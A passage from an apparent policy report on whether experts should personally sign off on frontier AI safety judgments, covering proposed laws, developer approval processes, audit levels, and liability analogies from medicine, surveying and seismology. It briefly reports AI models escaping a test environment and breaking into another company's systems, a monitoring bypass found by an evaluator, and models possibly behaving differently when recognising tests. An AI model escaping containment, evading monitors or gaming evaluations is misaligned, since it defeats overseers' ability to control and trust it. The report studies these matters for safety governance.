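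The state would assign these evaluators, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Unlike Boeing's unit members, they would not depend on the company for their jobs. The summary does not mention evaluators signing anything or being personally liable. Under the Act as summarized, a state agency, the Office of Emergency Services, would have the power to issue emergency orders, so an evaluator would supply information and an official would decide.

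An evaluator's legal position would depend heavily on who employed them. The state would probably defend its own employees and pay any damages, but contractors might be as exposed to liability as the FAA's consultant designees.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that California's attorney general is co-sponsoring AB 1 and a more aggressive bill, SB 27. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies can devote to using AI to develop better AI, and could cap how fast their AI's capabilities grow.

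Another group of bills from the same day includes criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human oversight, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). The effect on individuals would depend on whether "developer" meant only the company or also included the executives who approved the system or the engineers who assured them it was under control.

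*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three federal proposals. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, but the developer, rather than an evaluator who missed the problem, would be liable for its models' unintended actions against third parties. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so experts would have no federal rule to certify against.

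Anthropic has circulated its own draft in Congress. Evaluators under that draft would not need a licence, The Next Web reported in October 2026, so they would have none to lose. All of these are still proposals, and legislators may rewrite them, as they did SB 1047 and SB 813.

### Who approves a release inside the companies

Since no law yet requires an outside signature before release, the approvals that matter most are internal. The three leading developers have described theirs in published policies, which they revise often. The 2025 versions worked as follows:

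| Developer | Who advised | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal teams, who wrote reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designated, with oversight by a board committee |
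| Google DeepMind | Internal teams, who prepared a safety case | A "corporate governance body" that the policy did not name |

Anthropic's policy came closest to personal sign-off because it required two identifiable people to make the decision. OpenAI's policy gave the final decision to one person, who could reject the advisory group's recommendation and was responsible for accepting any remaining risk. An outsider could not tell from Google DeepMind's policy which individual to ask about the decision.

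These approvals are decisions, not statements about the model, like the highway authority's permission to open the footbridge. The policies set out no legal penalty for an executive who decides badly. The company may face lawsuits, and the board can dismiss the executive, as at any other company.

The Illinois Act will give these procedures some legal force. It requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which must describe how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. If a framework requires two executives to approve each release and only one does, the developer has broken the law, and the lead auditor should notice the missing approval. If both executives read the reports and approve a dangerous model, the developer has still met that requirement, and the auditor can certify that it did.

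This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that names two executives and sets them a strict procedure can fail its audit in more ways than one that refers vaguely to a governance body. The Act only slightly weakens this incentive, by requiring the auditor to assess how the developer has designated and empowered senior staff. That assessment might at least reveal who sits on such a body, unless the developer redacts it.

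Outside reviewers have less formal power than the executives. Illinois requires large developers to publish "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing each new model, and California has the same requirement in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law). A developer can comply by describing what an outside organisation did, without naming the people who did the work, obtaining their signatures or reporting whether they thought the model should be released.

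Developers' reports on new models have usually credited outside testers by organisation. Some reviewers also publish their own findings, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming did. Publishing makes them accountable, because other experts can criticise their reasoning. But it is not sign-off, because Google DeepMind's framework did not make a release depend on the reviewers' agreement. A European railway can likewise override its assessor's objections, but it must justify its disagreement in writing.

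### Britain's nominated individual

A legislature could hold an individual liable without asking anyone to guarantee that a system is safe, as British law on self-driving vehicles does. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company responsible for such a vehicle can commit an offence by giving the authorities false or misleading information about its safety, or by withholding information. The person the company has nominated to answer for the information it provides can also be liable. A more serious offence applies if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result.

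Nobody has tested this in court. In 2025 the government aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so the offences have probably not taken effect yet.

The British rule covers much the same conduct as California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives one person inside the company a reason to ask what the engineers know. A nominated individual could still argue, as Mark Forkner's lawyers did, that the engineers had kept quiet, but would have known since being appointed that the job included finding out what they knew.

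In the invented example, the company's own tests show that its filters stop 60 percent of dangerous requests. A nominated individual would have to worry about the claim that they stop "nearly all" of them. She would have less to fear from a report that gave the 60 percent figure and the opinion that the remaining risk was acceptable, even if that opinion later proved wrong.

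## Whether a frontier AI safety judgment can bear a personal signature

Britain's nominated individual will answer for information the company already holds. An expert who signs that a frontier model is safe enough has much less to go on. The industries described above suggest four conditions for holding somebody personally to such a judgment:

- The profession agrees on a standard of care, so that a court or board can tell carelessness from bad luck.
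- The signer can see the evidence that matters, and can ask for more or refuse to sign.
- Past results show who judges well.
- The claim is narrow enough to turn out wrong.

An engineer who checks an ordinary footbridge has all of these. Frontier AI meets each of them only in part.

### An unfinished standard of care

In an ordinary negligence case, a court can find a whole industry's habits inadequate, as in *T.J. Hooper*. Doctors and lawyers usually need only follow an established custom of their profession, even if only a minority follows it. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, thinks this customary standard is arguably a better fit for AI, because practices change quickly and experts disagree. He notes that NIST's AI risk management framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and cites a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable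 measurement methods".

Under a customary standard, an evaluator could defend a recognised method of testing even if other experts preferred a different one, but only once such a custom exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, finds no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for such audits. A signer also cannot adopt the standard of an older industry just by calling a document a safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI tend to rely on tests at release that found nothing wrong, with too little attention to how the developer designed and trained the model.

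Parts of a standard exist. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary frameworks such as NIST's can already influence what American courts treat as reasonable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 criteria for what a developer should report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

A developer could also set the standard for one system in advance. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a filed record that states when an approval expires, how the developer will monitor the system and what it will switch to if an alarm goes off. The footbridge's Approval in Principle lapses in a similar way. If a regulation required such a record, running the system past the expiry date would itself be a breach of duty (*negligence per se*), and a court would not have to decide what was reasonable.

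All this helps to establish whether somebody tested, reported and monitored properly, but not how much evidence an expert needs before calling the remaining risk acceptable.

### What an evaluator can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
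|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of testing through an interface, plus some internal documents | "In three weeks we found no evidence of this capability." | Capabilities that need skilled prompting; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the systems' internals, safety cases and staff | "We repeated the company's tests and got the same results." | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas nobody sampled |
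| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | "The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size." | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and several independent teams | "The company complied, even allowing for attempts to cheat." | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-2026 and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her, so an honest signature would have to state this assumption.

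*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which evaluators worked inside a developer. In March 2026 one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. An outside tester would have had little chance of finding this.

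The other case shows how restricted such access can be. OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research, a second research group, investigated at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. Their published report described these limits. If it had left them out, anyone who signed its conclusions would have overstated what the investigation could support.

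An evaluator with full access to an AI system still has very little control over it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer can change a system's behaviour by adding a tool or loosening a filter, without changing the model that the evaluator tested. Under Alabama's rules for engineers, the evaluator could therefore seal her own report, like the footbridge's independent checker, but not the model.

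### What a clean record proves

An expert who has approved many models without a catastrophe may be a good judge, or catastrophes may just be rare. Suppose that she has approved ten models, that each has been in use for two years, and that nothing terrible has happened. This gives her 20 clean model-years. If each model carried a yearly risk of 1 percent, the probability of that record is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

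If the yearly risk was 5 percent, it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The clean record is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. Someone who started out thinking the two risks equally probable should now put about 70 percent on the lower one. That leaves about a 30 percent chance that the models she has been approving carry the higher risk, which is five times as large.

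The record is even less informative when the risks are smaller:

| Yearly risks compared | Chance of 20 clean years at the lower risk | Chance at the higher risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| 0.3% and 1.5% | 0.94 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% and 0.6% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.1 |

The smaller figures come from published estimates of yearly risk for the whole world. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached certain capabilities. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model to estimate that if AI increased science students' abilities enough, the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist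 could rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

Waiting longer helps, but it risks the catastrophe itself. It would take 73 model-years without a catastrophe to make a 1 percent risk 20 times as likely as a 5 percent one. If the risk really was 5 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 98 percent. The calculation also treats each model-year as independent. Models from one developer share training methods and safeguards and may fail together, so a real record would contain less information.

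A catastrophe would not prove that the signer had judged the risk badly. An expert who correctly puts the risk at 1 percent per model-year has an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one catastrophe in 20 model-years. If the law punished signers for outcomes, it would sometimes ruin experts who had judged the risk well and would usually spare those who had not.

Evaluators already treat a lack of incidents as evidence of safety. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability. By the arithmetic above, one month without incident favours a 1 percent yearly risk over a 5 percent one by a factor of only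 1.003. The weeks of use are therefore very weak evidence about rare misbehaviour, though they are better evidence about capability, since the public would probably have noticed if the model could do something startling.

### Scoring experts on smaller questions

Experts can get faster feedback by predicting things that somebody will soon measure. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use AI models as well, including some models with their biosecurity safeguards removed. It then measured how many novices completed three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus.

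Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report the median forecasts:

| | Success with the internet only | Success with the internet and AI |
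|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions. A board that chose signers by scientific credentials might therefore choose badly, although this was one trial and the differences between groups were noisy.

A forecaster who predicts a trial well may still misjudge the risk of an epidemic. Before the results came out, the middle half of the forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 between 0.005 and 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The most accurate fifth had a median of 0.18 percent, not far below the 0.3 percent for everyone. There is no evidence yet of which forecasters are right about outbreaks. The trial also tested models from the summer of 2025, so its result cannot support signing off on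 a current model.

### One claim split into four statements

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "gives no meaningful help in making a biological weapon". This claim leaves out how much help would count as meaningful, who is asking for it, and how much that person could do without the model.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) separate descriptive claims, which report what a test found, from normative claims, which conclude that a model is safe enough. They find that developers disclose least about the most consequential claims. When a company reports that outside testers found no *uplift* (extra ability that people gain from the model) above a threshold, it almost never publishes the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold.

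The developer's claim breaks down into four statements, each reaching further than the one before:

| Statement | Could an expert sign it honestly? | What might count as negligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Method:** "We ran the tests on this version of the model as the protocol describes." | Yes, with access to the test records | Signing without opening the records, or without checking which version the team tested |
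| **Completeness:** "This report includes every relevant result." | Only somebody who can see all the records | Accepting the developer's list when the full records were available |
| **Opinion:** "In my opinion, the evidence puts the added risk below this threshold." | Yes, with reasons, limits and an expiry date | Having no adequate basis, or leaving out serious contrary evidence |
| **Guarantee:** "The model is safe." | No | Signing it at all |

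The method statement is the easiest to check if somebody wrote down the protocol beforehand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the researchers in the Active Site trial registered their design before the participants started, and their statistical plan later but before they learned which group was which. An auditor could compare those documents with what the researchers did. An evaluator who ran the protocol properly would not be negligent if it turned out to miss something, unless a competent evaluator would have seen the gap.

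To sign for completeness, an expert has to know whether anything is missing, and an outsider with AAL-1 access cannot know about a test that the developer ran and never mentioned. It would be fairer for an executive who controls the records to sign that nothing is missing, and for the outsider to sign that she found no omissions in the records she sampled. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, contains a modest statement of this kind. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR can vouch for this because the statement concerns only what METR saw.

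Most of the difficulty is in the opinion. Suppose the threshold is an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a terrorist epidemic, and the main evidence is a trial like Active Site's. The percentages in Active Site's trial correspond to about four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without. With so few successes, the data are consistent with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about 9 percentage points to raising it by about 6.

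*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* links an increase of 10 percentage points in students' success with an increase of 0.5 points in yearly risk. If the relationship is proportional, the 0.1-point threshold corresponds to an increase of 2 points in success:

0.1 ÷ 0.5 × 10 = 2.

The trial could not rule out an increase three times as large. This is only a rough illustration, because the tasks differ and the model's author stresses its uncertainty. But it shows that even when a well-run trial finds no benefit from AI, an expert may be unable to conclude from the trial alone that the risk is below the threshold. She would have to rely on other evidence or her own judgment, and she should state which in her signed opinion.

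In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticised the size and wording of a staff survey, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. An expert in that position could sign a statement that, in their opinion, the risk is very low, but should refuse to sign one saying that the report shows this.

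As in *Omnicare*, an honest opinion can be wrong without being misleading. An expert would be careless if she read only the developer's summary. She might be dishonest if she knowingly left out that a colleague had got far more dangerous answers with better prompts.

Nobody could investigate everything that the claim "the model is safe" covers, including its use with tools the developer has not yet connected. "Safe" is also too vague to hold a signer to, because after an accident she could argue that she meant another kind of safety. An executive can instead sign a decision, such as "I have read these results, I accept the remaining risk, and I authorise the release."

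### Arguments for a signature

Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including work by subcontractors, and suggest in a footnote that the lead auditor's signature may be appropriate. One of their reasons is that signatures have improved financial audits, but the British, American and Dutch studies together support this less strongly than the footnote implies. Their better reason is that a lead auditor might be a respectable front for a subcontractor who does all the real work and has a conflict of interest. A lead auditor who must sign for that work has a reason to find out how the subcontractor did it.

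Choi argues more broadly for scrutinising individuals, objecting that rules about the technical features of AI systems let engineers "dissociate themselves from the harms they impose on others". Under negligence law, courts would examine how carefully people designed, tested and maintained a system. Liability would not necessarily bankrupt them, since their employers would share it.

The power to refuse has less support among writers on AI, and the best evidence for it comes from aviation, where a Boeing employee's refusal could hold up an aircraft. Charnock and colleagues propose a weaker arrangement, in which a senior employee would be formally accountable for responding to the evaluators' findings, and serious concerns would go to the board and eventually to a government body. An evaluator's signature would give her more power than this only if the developer could not release the model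 without it.

Names also make disagreement easier to see. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the names of four authors and two internal reviewers on a judgment that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the internal review and an independent one by METR along with the report, so readers can compare the named authors' judgment with the reviewers' views.

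### Arguments against

One objection is that the signer would become a scapegoat. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may face liability far out of proportion to their fees and their contribution to the harm. Lawyers for Mark Forkner, an employee, made a similar complaint. An evaluator who spent three weeks with a model did not choose its training data or decide to release it. This is a strong argument against making her sign a guarantee, but a much weaker one against making her sign for her own tests.

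A signature could also reassure people falsely. Charnock and colleagues think that announcing that a review took place, without giving its findings, could create a "false sense of security". An eminent name would also make a safety case that was only "paper safety" more persuasive. European railway assessors must state the limits of their review in their reports. Printing such limits beside the signature would help, but not for readers who see only a headline saying that experts approved the model.

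The lack of a settled standard is a harder problem, because a jury might invent one after a disaster. Choi's partial answer is to start with practices that are obviously unacceptable. Cybersecurity organisations have begun to list the worst practices in their field, and he wants a similar list for AI development. Experts who cannot agree on how much testing is enough might still agree that nobody should sign without knowing which version of the model the team tested.

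### Should the developer pay instead?

Some people would put the liability on the company that profits from the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 or more deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, within 12 months. If several developers contributed to a model, each could owe the full amount and then seek a share from the others.

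Supporters of strict liability argue that negligence law is too narrow. An essay in Noema compares AI with a driver who hits somebody in a large SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether it was reasonable to drive such a heavy vehicle. According to a commentary published by LawAI, courts are likely to treat AI companies the same way, asking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether anyone should have built such a system with so little knowledge of how to control it. A strictly liable company has to consider that second question too, because it must pay for the harm even if it wasn't negligent.

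The model bill would largely protect outside evaluators, because only frontier developers would be liable under it and they could not shift that liability to an evaluator by contract. Evaluators could still face ordinary negligence claims, since the bill preserves other law. Some executives might be less protected, because the bill's definition of a developer includes "any person" who controls one through day-to-day authority over the training, evaluation or release of models. That could arguably cover a chief executive.

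Strict liability also has limits. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular model, and that even a large company cannot pay for a big enough catastrophe, which is the judgment-proof problem on a larger scale. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one. Choi adds that strict liability works best when the company knows how to prevent the harm cheaply, and is only a penalty when nobody knows how.

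One compromise comes from nuclear power, where American law caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as Kierans and colleagues describe. Victims can expect to be paid quickly up to the cap, but the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident might do.

A personal signature is still useful when the developer must pay for every catastrophe, because its executives rely on what evaluators tell them when deciding whether to release a model. The developer can owe compensation for the harm while the evaluator is responsible for the truth of her own statement. This division of liability also answers much of the objection that signing would make evaluators scapegoats, because victims would have little reason to seek compensation from an evaluator who could not pay them anyway.

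### Answering for honesty and care

Since outcomes reveal so little about judgment, it makes more sense to hold a signer liable for dishonesty or careless work than for being wrong. Consider two invented evaluators:

- Ana follows a registered protocol, reports that her trial could not rule out moderate uplift, and explains why she still thinks the risk is below the threshold. A year later a terrorist uses the model to start an epidemic.
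- Ben deletes an alarming result and signs the same opinion. Nothing happens.

A rule based on outcomes would punish Ana and ignore Ben. A rule based on honesty and care would do the reverse.

In outline, Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith, follow established best practice and handle sensitive information responsibly. Evaluators would have to show that they had met these conditions if challenged, so the protection would not be blanket immunity. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a harm that the audit was supposed to cover. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could promise by contract not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Such a promise would not prevent an injured third party from suing.

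Ben's case is harder because he has injured no one, so nobody can sue him for negligence. A licensing board could discipline him, but frontier AI evaluators have no such board. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors, which could inspect audits and withdraw credentials. They also mention having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would be a good way to find Ben's missing result. Without such checks, the rule would mostly apply after disasters, when juries are least likely to be patient with Ana.

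### Signed dissents

A sign-off form should let an expert with doubts sign a disagreement, so that she doesn't have to choose between endorsing the claim and declining to sign. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside an evaluation's findings and want developers to explain why they reject important recommendations. METR's review of the sabotage report shows how useful a partial dissent can be. METR accepted the overall conclusion but doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, because the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

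A signed dissent protects the expert from later claims that she approved everything, and gives a regulator something specific to investigate. A developer that releases the model anyway would have to explain its decision if the dissenter turned out to be right. But an expert who dissents may lose work if the developer controls her next contract, and a cautious expert might dissent every time to protect herself. The form should therefore require her to state which evidence she disputes, how high she thinks the risk is and what result would change her mind. If the experts on both sides also predicted the result of the next laboratory trial, readers would gradually learn whose opinions deserved more weight.

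## How liability changes who accepts the role

An expert who fears losing work over a dissent, or her savings over a mistake, can turn the job down. Liability therefore affects who signs as well as how carefully they do it. If a strict rule mostly drives away people who judge risk well, sign-offs could get worse even though the remaining signers have more reason to take care.

### When the fee is worth the risk

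Suppose a developer offers an outside expert $60,000 to check a safety case and sign an opinion on it. A successful claim over the opinion would cost $5 million. Her insurance would pay $2 million of that, leaving an uninsured loss of $3 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If she weighs only the average cost, she should accept when

fee ≥ cost of effort + chance of a claim × uninsured loss.

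She expects to spend $25,000 worth of her time and puts the chance of a claim at 2 percent. Her expected cost is

$25,000 + 0.02 × $3,000,000 = $85,000,

so she declines. A colleague would do the same work but puts the chance at 0.5 percent. His expected cost is $40,000, and he accepts. If the real chance is 2 percent for both of them, the developer has hired the worse judge of risk for a job that consists of judging risk. Asking more experts makes the problem worse, because whoever says yes will tend to be the one who underestimates the danger most. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the *winner's curse*.

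Liability selects much better if care really lowers the risk and experts know how careful they are:

| | Careful expert | Careless expert |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of effort | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of a claim | 0.5% | 4% |
| Expected uninsured loss | $15,000 | $120,000 |
| Total expected cost | $55,000 | $130,000 |
| Response to a $60,000 fee | Accepts | Declines |

Without any liability, both experts would accept, and the careless one could undercut the careful one by offering to sign for little more than $10,000. The careless expert drops out once the uninsured loss passes $1.25 million, because a 4 percent chance of losing that much is an expected cost of $50,000. The careful expert stays until the loss passes $4 million, so only careful people take the job between those two amounts. Above $4 million, nobody who understands the risk accepts.

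Liability screens out careless experts only if careless work makes a liability claim more likely. If every expert faced a 2 percent chance of a claim regardless of how well they worked, the job would cost the careful expert $100,000 and the careless one $70,000, so a fee of $80,000 would attract only the careless one.

Who accepts the role also depends on how accurately experts judge their own risk and how much they have to lose. A careless expert who believes his risk is 0.5 percent expects a total cost of $25,000 and accepts. A careless expert who knows his risk but has only $200,000 to lose also accepts, because his expected total cost is $18,000.

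### Doctors mostly stay

Medicine has the best data on whether liability makes people leave a profession. Studdert and colleagues (2019) followed 480,894 American doctors from 2008 to 2015 and counted the malpractice claims that the doctors or their insurers had paid since 2003. Eighty-nine percent had none, and the 2.3 percent with two or more accounted for 38.9 percent of all claims.

Of these doctors, 449 had five or more claims, when fewer than one would be expected if claims occurred at random. Some of this reflects the kind of work they do, since surgeons were overrepresented among doctors with three or more claims. But so much clustering is hard to explain by bad luck, so a history of claims probably carries some information about the doctor.

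Doctors with one paid claim had 9 percent higher odds of stopping practice than those with none, and doctors with five or more had 45 percent higher odds. Liability removed a few of the riskiest doctors, but 92.8 percent of those with five or more claims kept practicing. Doctors in that group also had more than twice the odds of moving into solo practice as doctors with no claims, and fewer colleagues would see their mistakes there.

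Evidence that liability improves care is mixed. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) discusses a review of 37 studies that found no association between greater liability exposure and better care. But Zabinski and Black found that preventable injuries rose after states limited damages, which suggests that liability can improve care.

American doctors' groups have long argued that lawsuits also drive good doctors away. An early national study, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Impact of Malpractice Reforms on the Supply of Physician Services* (2005), gave them some support. It found that the number of doctors grew less from 1985 to 2001 in states that had not reformed their malpractice laws.

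Later studies mostly found that liability had little effect on the supply of doctors. Researchers who tracked more than 47,000 Pennsylvania doctors from 1993 to 2002 concluded that sharply rising insurance costs had barely changed the number in high-risk specialties, Claims Journal (2007) reported. Hyman, Silver and colleagues (2015), in *Does tort reform affect physician supply?*, found no evidence that doctors had been deserting Texas before its 2003 reform or arrived in large numbers afterwards, as the reform's supporters claimed. Paik, Black and Hyman, in *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians*, examined nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005. They found no increase in doctors overall, in rural areas or in high-risk specialties, except possibly in plastic surgery. Their estimates were precise enough that they probably did not miss a large effect.

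*Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?* (Matsa, 2007) may explain why. Using county records from 1970 to 2000, Matsa found that caps did not change the supply of doctors for the average resident, but increased the supply of specialists in the most rural areas by 10 to 12 percent. Kellogg Insight explains that most doctors can pass the cost of liability on to patients, who need treatment and will pay, so liability has little effect on doctors' incomes. Rural specialists bear more uninsured litigation costs and lose more patients if they raise their prices. Paik and colleagues did not find a rural effect for the later caps, so the effect may not be the same size elsewhere.

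The acceptance rule predicts this pattern. A doctor has little uninsured loss to weigh against her income if her insurer pays claims and she passes the premium on to patients. A self-employed AI evaluator with two or three possible clients and incomplete insurance would be more like the rural specialist. The studies of doctors are therefore weak evidence that evaluators would tolerate liability as well as doctors do.

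### Wall assessors who lost their insurance

British fire engineers and surveyors faced a loss of insurance after the Grenfell Tower fire. In June 2017 the fire spread up the combustible cladding of the London block of flats and killed 72 people. Mortgage lenders then wanted an expert's opinion on the outside walls of other tall blocks before lending on the flats inside. The assessor recorded this opinion on a form called the EWS1, which RICS, the surveyors' professional body, had developed with two lenders' associations.

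An assessor who missed dangerous cladding could face claims from all the owners in a building, and many insurers no longer wanted the risk. *Government-backed PII scheme for EWS-1 assessors*, a July 2022 notice from the FIA, the fire industry's trade body, described a "significant shortage" of insurers willing to cover this work. Some buyers couldn't get a mortgage because nobody would sign the EWS-1 form.

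The government promised a remedy in February 2021 but did not launch its insurance scheme until September 2022. A private insurer sold the policies and handled claims, and the government took on the losses. MHCLG's *EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme* (2025), the housing ministry's account to Parliament, explains that the policies lasted 15 years, so claims are possible until 2038. Only accredited professionals with suitable training could buy a policy, and auditors checked the insured assessments against a published method, PAS 9980.

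Few assessors bought a policy. The ministry did not tell Parliament how many were sold, but the projected losses give some idea of the uptake. Before the launch, government actuaries expected losses to average about £100 million, whereas claims on the policies actually sold can now cost at most £70 million. The premiums were meant to pay for the whole scheme but fell short. It closed on 30 October 2023, after 13 months, because assessors could by then buy wider cover from ordinary insurers at a competitive price.

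The ministry credits the government with helping to restart the market. It may have helped, but insurers might have returned anyway, and lenders had meanwhile begun to rely less on the form. It is clearer that a scheme that takes 19 months to arrive is little use to an assessor whose policy has already run out, or to a family trying to sell a flat.

RICS tried instead to increase the number of assessors by setting up a training course. It still expected a registered fire engineer to assess high-risk residential buildings above 18 metres, but someone who had completed the course could survey the wall and report to the engineer, who then made the overall judgment. This makes better use of scarce engineers, although an engineer who relies on another person's survey when signing needs to know how good the survey was.

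### Convicted for reassurance in L'Aquila

The Italian experts who advised on earthquakes faced prison, which insurance cannot cover. Early in 2009, a series of small tremors worried residents of L'Aquila, a town in central Italy. Members of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on disasters, met there on 31 March. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

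Prosecutors argued that the experts had failed to warn residents adequately of the danger, not that they should have predicted the earthquake. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a public official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Physics World reported that the trial judge, Marco Billi, condemned their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of the civil protection service.

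The day after the verdict, the commission's president, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned with several colleagues. *5 Italian officials quit in protest over convictions tied to quake warning* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reports that he believed the verdict made it impossible for professionals to give impartial advice. Claims Journal (2012) reports predictions that experts would avoid such work in Italy altogether.

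The resignations lasted about a week. The environment minister said he hoped an appeal court would overturn the verdict, and Maiani received what he called an encouraging signal from the prime minister's office. PreventionWeb's *Italian scientists suspend resignation over quake ruling* reports that the commission then suspended its resignation. No law had changed, but its members could reasonably think they were now less likely to go to prison.

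Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that an appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014. The court also reduced the sentence of Bernardo De Bernardinis, then deputy head of the civil protection service, to two years. He had publicly played down the earthquake danger. A year later, Italy's highest court upheld both the acquittals and his conviction, according to INGV, the national geophysics institute.

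The final result in the L'Aquila case separated scientific opinion from public reassurance, a useful distinction for signers to remember. But according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015), the proceedings lasted about five years. An expert deciding whether to join such a commission has to consider the chance of being prosecuted and acquitted, as well as the chance of being convicted. Commission members gain some prestige and little money, so even a small chance of five years in court can outweigh the benefits.

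The episode is weaker evidence of a lasting shortage, because the resignations were a public protest aimed partly at the government, and these experts were willing to return within days. Experts who quietly declined later invitations matter more to this question, but nobody seems to have counted them.

### Security chiefs after Uber and SolarWinds

Chief information security officers, who run companies' defences against hackers, have been similarly alarmed. In 2022 an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, for concealing a 2016 theft of customers' and drivers' data. He got three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating*.

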